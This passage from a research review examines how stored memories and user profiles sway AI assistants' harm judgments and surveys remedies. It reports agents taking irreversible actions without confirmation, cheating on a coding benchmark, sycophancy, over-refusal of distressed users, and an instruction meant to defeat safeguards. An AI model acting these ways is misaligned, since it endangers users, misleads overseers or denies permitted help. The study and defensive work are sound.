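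The third omission is a prompt that does not invite the model to use its memories. Guo and colleagues' prompt asked for "a natural, spoken tone, optionally using relevant memory or user personality details when appropriate". The no-memory condition used the same template, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference. But the wording could have made the memories more influential than they would be under a neutral prompt or one that put safety first.

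### Memories that leak into other tasks

Other experiments measure whether memories change answers they should not affect. These experiments don't count refusals, but they help show whether a memory's content matters or only its presence.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 pairings of a question with a set of 4 to 16 memories. 200 of them tested whether a memory from one part of the user's life would distort an answer about another. Another 200 tested for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. In the remaining 100, the memories were useful for answering the question. A model failed one of the first 400 if any of its three replies showed the problem.

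The median failure rate was 53 percent for memories from unrelated areas and about 98 percent for sycophancy. The researchers ran an automated search for combinations that make models fail, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. On memories from unrelated areas, GPT-5.2 failed 4 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 18 percent, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B 91 percent.

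Pulipaka and colleagues then swapped the memories at random between questions, which comes close to supplying unrelated filler. Failures on the questions about unrelated areas fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so truly unrelated memories had far less effect than memories that shared a broad idea or a phrase with the question. This favours explanations based on what the memory says, such as intent legitimation, over averaging. But a slightly lower estimate of harm is hard for a judge to see, unlike an irrelevant remark in a reply.

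Zhang and colleagues put the same 400 problem cases through working memory systems, which choose the memories themselves. Averaged over six models, the sycophancy rate rose from 19 percent without memory to between 40 and 45 percent with it, depending on the system. They also gave the models 105 tasks in which everyday traits, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort, could affect safety settings in unrelated software work. The settings included validation, logging and approval steps. The average failure rate was 39 percent without memory and 61 to 76 percent with it. (The paper's introduction gives 5.1 percent for the first figure, which its own table contradicts.)

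An agent that remembers its user is impatient skips checks because impatience implies that the user wants speed. A memory that the user likes films would presumably not have this effect, although the dilution explanation predicts that it would weaken the agent's judgment about as much.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own memories. During small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent recorded this in a note, and a new session loaded the note before a task with much higher stakes. The researchers counted an agent's behavior as unsafe if it took an irreversible step without asking the user or running an available check.

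On everyday tasks such as payments and care visits, the note raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from 0.4 to 79 percent. The increase was smaller for newer models, from 1.3 to 16 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1.3 to 5 percent for Claude Fable 5. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while correctly updating outdated software tests. Those notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29 to 74 percent, but Fable 5's only from 18 to 19 percent.

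These notes contain preferences and procedures, so they are not irrelevant in the way a film hobby is. They matter here mainly because different notes pushed judgments in different directions. With notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem, the weaker of two, 84 percent of the time, up from 52.5 percent. With notes from users who had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem only 24 percent of the time, down from 55 percent, even though it was the stronger one. Both preferences started near an even split and moved away from it, whereas dilution would have kept them near it.

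Liang and colleagues also put a profile of unrelated personal interests, such as gardening, before the notes in the memory file. The profile filled 60 to 85 percent of the file. In eight comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the rate of unsafe actions changed by at most 5 percentage points. A larger change would be expected if the models averaged everything in their memory, because so much unrelated material would weaken the effect of the note about confirmation.

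A longer profile reduced Sonnet 4.6's average rate from 80 to 53 percent. Most of that drop occurred because Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer notes that stated a standing rule. When it wrote such a rule, the rate stayed at about 80 percent even with the longest profile. This is evidence against simple averaging in these models. But an explicit rule may resist dilution better than evidence of harm does, since a model can follow the rule without weighing it against anything.

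### Why memories and self-descriptions had opposite effects

The PS-Bench and self-description experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Yildirim's self-description | Guo and colleagues' memories |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, mostly from late 2025 | Five, mostly older |
| Task | Jobs of several steps with tools | One reply in a conversation |
| Prompt | A direct order to do the task | An invitation to chat and use memories |
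| Details | The same job and hobbies every time | Three facts chosen for each request |
| Outcome | Refusals and task completion | Harmful replies |
| Harmless requests | Yes | No |

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because both experiments tested DeepSeek-V3.2. It refused harmful agent tasks more often when given the self-description, but in PS-Bench, memories more than doubled its rate of harmful replies.

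The difference in outcome measures doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. A model can give a safe reply without refusing, so fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful replies. But DeepSeek also completed less of the harmful agent tasks when it had the self-description, so the two experiments would still show opposite effects on a measure closer to Guo and colleagues'.

The tasks may matter more. Agent tasks are instructions to carry out, and most have little to do with the user's free time. Several PS-Bench categories, such as self-harm and medical advice, concern matters on which people often seek personal support. Knowing someone's circumstances could encourage a model to respond warmly and engage with a request it should decline.

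The prompts probably have an effect in the same direction. "Here is what I want you to do:" sounds like an order, while Guo and colleagues asked for a relaxed conversation. When Yildirim added an instruction to fulfil every request, however questionable, DeepSeek refused none of the harmful tasks, with or without the self-description. Wording can therefore overwhelm the effect of a personal detail, although Yildirim's instruction was a deliberate attempt to defeat the model's safeguards and Guo and colleagues' prompt was not.

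Relevance is another likely cause. The project coordinator's films preceded every task, so they would rarely have given a reason for the request. A memory system searches for facts close to the request, so it might find one that does. *PersistBench* supports this explanation, since memories had much less influence when they were swapped at random rather than matched to the question.

But one of Guo and colleagues' tests suggests that facts don't have to be chosen for each request to have this effect. When they added a profile of the user's character to the retrieved memories, GPT-4o mini's harmful-response rate rose from 28.1 to 33.6 percent with LDAgent and from 28.7 to 35.4 percent with MemOS, with some of the largest increases on self-harm and medical requests. A general profile is much closer to Yildirim's self-description than a retrieved memory is, yet it still made the model more lenient.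 That again suggests the task and the prompt as the explanation, unless the profiles contained traits that seemed to excuse the requests.

Dilution alone cannot easily explain why DeepSeek became stricter on agent tasks. Intent legitimation combined with a shift in caution fits the two results better. A bland introduction would give the model no reason to excuse a harmful task and might make it slightly more careful, while a memory or profile that suited the request would make it more lenient.

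That combination is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. A direct test would swap the two texts, putting the project coordinator's job and hobbies in PS-Bench's memory slot and the retrieved memories in front of the agent tasks.

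## Ways to keep irrelevant details from counting

Getting people to think harder about irrelevant facts has not stopped those facts from weakening their judgments. Removing the facts has worked better, and there are signs that the same is true of language models.

### Remedies for people

Having to justify a judgment often improves it. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who had to do so relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to be an exception. Before showing any evidence, they told half their participants that researchers would interview them about how they had formed their impressions, and asked them to sign a form permitting a recording. They assured the other half that nobody, not even the experimenter, could trace their answers.

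Expecting an interview made dilution worse, but it also made people respond more strongly to useful facts. When additional facts supported the same conclusion about David, participants who expected an interview placed his risk 3.65 points from the neutral answer, compared with 2.65 points for the others. The pressure to justify themselves led people to use more of what they had read but did not make them better at choosing what to use.

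A more direct remedy is to have people separate the useful facts from the useless ones. Kemmelmeier (2004) tested this in three experiments with 259 participants in total, reported in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. Telling participants to distinguish the two kinds of fact did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless facts before making their judgment. The experiments may have been too small to detect a slight benefit from the instructions, but removing the useless facts clearly worked better.

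This result doesn't fit the conversational explanation well, because people who have just labelled a fact useless should no longer assume that a speaker mentioned it for a reason. It also seems to conflict with Igou and Bless's finding that dilution did not occur after a warning that some information might be irrelevant. Timing may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. A warning can stop people from working a fact into their impression as they read, but they can sort facts only after reading them.

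Working in a group does not seem to help either. In another experiment, irrelevant information influenced the predictions of small groups in the same way as those of individuals. Letting members rate each fact's usefulness before making a prediction did not reduce the effect. Like Kemmelmeier's sorting, the ratings did not remove the useless facts from view.

Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, reviewed remedies for hiring but did not test them. They recommend crossing out useless facts, deciding in advance how to use the information, and considering why a first choice might be wrong. The last could backfire if, like expecting an interview, it leads people to search the useless facts for meaning.

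Their review also gives a reason to distrust people who say they will ignore something. In a 2015 experiment by Dalal and other colleagues, adults with hiring experience received a rumour about a job candidate. They said they believed rumours less than other information and were less likely to use them. But they judged the candidate the same way as people who received the same information without being told it was a rumour.

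The most reliable remedy in the review is to collect the same valid information about everyone and combine it with a fixed formula. An employer might add 60 percent of a test score to 40 percent of a structured interview score. An applicant with scores of 80 and 70 then gets 76 regardless of which football team they support, because the formula doesn't include that detail. Dalal and colleagues cite evidence that simple formulas like this outperform human judges, although people who make hiring decisions tend to dislike them. A less strict approach is to set formal rules for how to use each source of information. Earlier research found that such rules reduce reliance on useless information.

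A formula can still contain a bad rule. Amazon used ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to train a program to screen applicants, and the program learned to prefer men. A formula also leaves out any useful fact that its designer did not foresee.

### The closest counterparts for models

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on a model's harm judgments using strictly irrelevant personal details. Some have been tried on related problems, and the others are inferred from the human experiments.

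| Remedy for people | Effect on dilution in people | Counterpart for models | Tests on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting to justify the judgment | Increased it | Asking for reasons | Mixed results on medical and probability tasks |
| A warning that some facts may be irrelevant | Removed it in one study | Telling the model to ignore them | Mixed results on arithmetic, medicine, race and gender |
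| Sorting or rating the facts | No reduction found | Flagging risky memories but leaving them in the input | Fewer harmful responses, possibly through general caution |
| Crossing out useless facts | Removed it | Filtering memories, or judging the request without the profile | Filtering reduced harmful responses; judging without the details worked for race and gender |
| Scoring by a fixed formula | Useless facts cannot enter the score | A fixed list of facts that may affect a harm judgment | None found |

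### Telling a model to ignore details or explain itself

Telling models to ignore irrelevant information helped with Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems but had no significant effect on MedDistractQA's medical questions. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither.

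The model's answer to the version without race or gender is the baseline. The table gives the average distance from that baseline, in log-odds, when the prompt included those details along with various instructions.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
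| Remove them from the text, then answer that version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 would turn a probability of 50 percent into 98 percent. Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model gave without the information. The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but an instruction to ignore race and gender also made both models more likely to say yes in general.

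That side effect matters for harm judgments because an instruction to ignore a user's profile could change how readily a model refuses without reducing the profile's influence. An experimenter who counted only refusals of harmful requests might wrongly conclude that the instruction had removed that influence.

Instructions can also overcorrect. In a second experiment, the models chose between two sides of a dispute, one of which was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by default. When Christian and Mazor told it not to be biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user.

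GPT-4.1 is no longer current, but newer models still seem to have the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained susceptible to anchoring, where a number mentioned beforehand pulls a judgment toward it. Neither an instruction to ignore the number nor step-by-step reasoning removed the effect.

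The effect of asking a model for reasons depends on what it has to explain. The models in the psychiatric audit had to account for every feature, which may have led them to give weight to trivial ones. In *When to Stop Asking*, however, reasoning reduced the influence of irrelevant text.

Jhang found a similar contrast in probability problems with known answers. Having models break the calculation into short steps almost eliminated the error, but when models gave several estimates, asking them to weight each one raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Harm judgments can't be calculated with a formula, so a model asked to explain one might behave more like Tetlock and Boettger's participants, though only the human research supports that prediction.

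### Filtering memories before the model sees them

Irrelevant facts are easier to remove from an assistant's stored memories than from a self-description that the user types, because the software can leave some memories out. Most memory systems already select memories by similarity to the request, but they select too many.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users. Even for the some questions that had nothing to do with the user's life, the memory systems retrieved memories, most with low similarity to the question. On these questions, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping unnecessary personal details out of its answers when it had no memory, and 38.0 with MemU, one of the systems from PS-Bench.

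A stricter similarity cut-off would remove many of these memories, but it would not help with the questions that Hu and colleagues wrote to seem related to a user's interests without being about them. For those questions, MemU's memories averaged around 80 percent similarity. The team also tried re-ranking, filtering and compressing the retrieved memories. These methods helped somewhat, but often made the models worse at using memories when they should.

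This limits what a relevance filter can do for safety. If a user asks about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, the filter would probably drop a memory that they like films, which would prevent dilution. But if they ask how to start an uncontrolled fire, it would probably keep a memory of camping trips, because both concern the outdoors and fire. That kind of memory is the most likely to cause intent legitimation. Filters that look for malicious content would not catch it either, because harmless memories contain nothing malicious, as Liang and colleagues point out about their own agents' notes.

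Zhang and colleagues designed MemGate, a small neural network that filters memories. After a memory system retrieves candidate memories by similarity, MemGate compares each one with the request and weakens the parts of that memory's numerical representation that do not suit the task. It changes neither the stored memories nor the model that writes the answer.

In tests of the personal agent OpenClaw running on GPT-4o mini, MemGate reduced the harmful-response rate from 16.8 to 4.4 percent. The share of cases in which a memory from one area of life distorted an answer about another fell from 27.0 to 3.5 percent. The agent could still use its memories, and its score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about a user's past conversations, rose slightly from 38.9 to 40.8.

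Unlike a warning, a filter does not tell the model to be careful, so general caution is less likely to explain these results. But the results do not show why the memories had been harmful. Removing a memory would help whether it had diluted the harm judgment, justified the request or made the model less cautious overall. To find out, an experimenter could put back only the unrelated memories and see whether harmful responses rose again.

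### Flagging memories and adding a reminder

Guo and colleagues used PS-Bench to test a remedy that keeps all the memories. Before the assistant answers, a model reads the request and the retrieved memories and lists any memories that could make the request seem justified. It then writes a reminder of two to four sentences telling the assistant not to use personal information to excuse or soften a dangerous request. The assistant receives the reminder along with the memories.

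They tried this on GPT-4o mini with three memory systems. The memory score is again from LoCoMo.

| Memory system | Harmful responses, no reminder | Harmful responses, reminder | Memory score, no reminder | Memory score, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 or 21.2 |

The reminder reduced harmful responses by 27.4 percent on average. It hardly affected how well MemOS and MemU used memory but made A-Mem considerably worse at it. A-Mem's score with the reminder is 24.38 in the paper's main table, a loss of 19 percent, but 21.16 in the appendix, a loss of 29 percent. The appendix figure is more likely to be right, because 24.38 is also A-Mem's score without the reminder on another measure in the main table and may have been copied by mistake.

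Guo and colleagues take the remedy's success as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the harm. But if the remedy only cancelled the effect of the memories, the harmful-response rate should return to 23.1 percent, the rate without memory. With MemOS and MemU, it fell about 3.5 points below that. These differences are slightly larger than the margin of error, so they are probably not just chance.

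The detailed results make general caution look even more likely. On requests in the abuse category, the rate was 52 percent without memory and 47 percent with MemOS, so there was no increase for the reminder to undo, but the reminder still reduced the rate to 38 percent. On requests tailored to each user's life, the reminder reduced the average rate with A-Mem from 35 to 15 percent, far below the 28 percent without memory. With the reminder, the rate was below the no-memory level for all ten users.

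The wording of the instructions would also encourage caution. They tell the model that writes the reminder to treat expressions of distress or hopelessness as grounds for refusal, even when the user is only describing a feeling. The assistant should refuse first and may then gently redirect the user, so someone who mentions feeling hopeless while asking for ordinary support might get a refusal. The instructions also tell the model that flags memories to be highly sensitive, and it flagged all three outdoor memories in the illegal-modification case described earlier.

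Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Scores on LoCoMo's harmless questions stayed stable for MemOS and MemU, which suggests that the reminder did not make the assistant refuse simple questions about the user's past. But over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and LoCoMo does not test those. Testing the same reminder without any memories would show how much of the improvement comes from caution alone.

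### Judging the request before showing the profile

An assistant could also judge the request without seeing anything about the user. A first call to the model would contain only the request and return a harm judgment. If the request passed, a second call would add the profile and write the answer. Irrelevant details in the profile could not affect the first judgment, whether through dilution, base-rate neglect or a shift in caution.

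Christian and Mazor's work is the closest test of this idea. They let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself, which saw nothing else. To measure the effect of the copy's answer, the researchers supplied answers to correctly edited questions. Both models usually followed these answers, and their decisions came closer to those made without the information than they did under any of the instructions. The decisions also no longer significantly favoured any race or gender.

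The models were less reliable when they had to use the tool themselves. Told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. Gendered pronouns remained in 78 percent of Qwen's messages to the copy and 33 percent of GPT-4.1's. Having the assistant's software remove the profile would therefore be safer, though this is easy for stored memories and harder for details that a user has included in the request itself.

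A model that sees the profile afterwards may also overrule the first judgment. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83 percent of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76 percent of the time when it didn't. Judging harm without the profile would protect against irrelevant details only if the second call could not reverse the judgment. Even then, the second call could reveal too much in its answer.

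### Details that change what is safe

The main objection to removing personal details is that some of them help determine whether a request is harmful. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) collects requests that are safe for most people but dangerous for a particular user. For example, an agent can safely buy beer for most adults, but not for someone who is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder. The paper's test, U-SafeBench, pairs 157 profiles describing medical conditions or criminal records with 1,507 harmful instructions. It also includes 429 benign instructions, in which an ordinary profile replaces the risky one.

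A model that judged these requests without the profile would accept nearly all of them, because the researchers chose requests that are harmless when an ordinary person makes them. Filtering out health information for privacy would also lead the model to accept nearly all of them.

However, most of the 18 models made poor use of the profile even when they had it. On average, they refused 18.6 percent of the harmful instructions and 18.4 percent of the benign ones, so the profiles appear to have made almost no difference overall. The comparison is rough because the two sets may contain different mixes of questions and shopping tasks, and models refused questions much more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, refusing 63.8 percent of the harmful instructions and 30.5 percent of the benign ones.

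In and colleagues improved these results by having the model first read the profile and write guidelines about what it should not provide to that user, then answer the request with those guidelines in view. Across 15 models, average refusals of harmful instructions rose from 21.3 to 28.0 percent, while the share of benign instructions that the models fulfilled fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals of harmful instructions rose to 83.5 percent and its fulfilment of benign ones rose from 69.5 to 74.6 percent, a combination that a general increase in caution could not produce. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused fewer harmful instructions with this method.

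All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the scoring favours refusal, so a model that answers a pregnant user's question with a clear warning may fail. The right answer is also less obvious for criminal records than for medical conditions. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask how to start a fire quickly is planning arson, and a past conviction multiplies the odds by 50. The probability that a user with a conviction is planning arson is then about 5 percent, so most refusals would turn away someone with an innocent reason for asking.

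In more recent tests, some memories are also legitimate reasons to change a decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) tests a system that decides whether an agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or refuse. In one set of paired cases, adding a memory changes the correct decision. An agent should ask before making a routine change to a file if the user considers such changes irreversible. It can go ahead with an action that would normally need confirmation if the user has already approved it. *PReMind* (2026) covers requests about images that may show a hazard, and includes the decision whether to consult personal memory. Memory can help an assistant choose precautions or decide what to tell emergency responders.

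A possible compromise is to judge the request without the profile, then run a second check using only facts that bear on safety, such as a medical condition or an earlier threat. The second check could make the assistant more cautious but not less. OpenAI's separate safety summaries already keep some signs of risk apart from ordinary memory, although the model can still see that memory. A one-way check would prevent a user's hobby from making a dangerous request seem acceptable. It would also prevent a genuine firework licence from making an answer about ignition more helpful, and it would misjudge *SAFETY SENTRY*'s cases of prior approval. No published test appears to have measured whether the protection outweighs these drawbacks.
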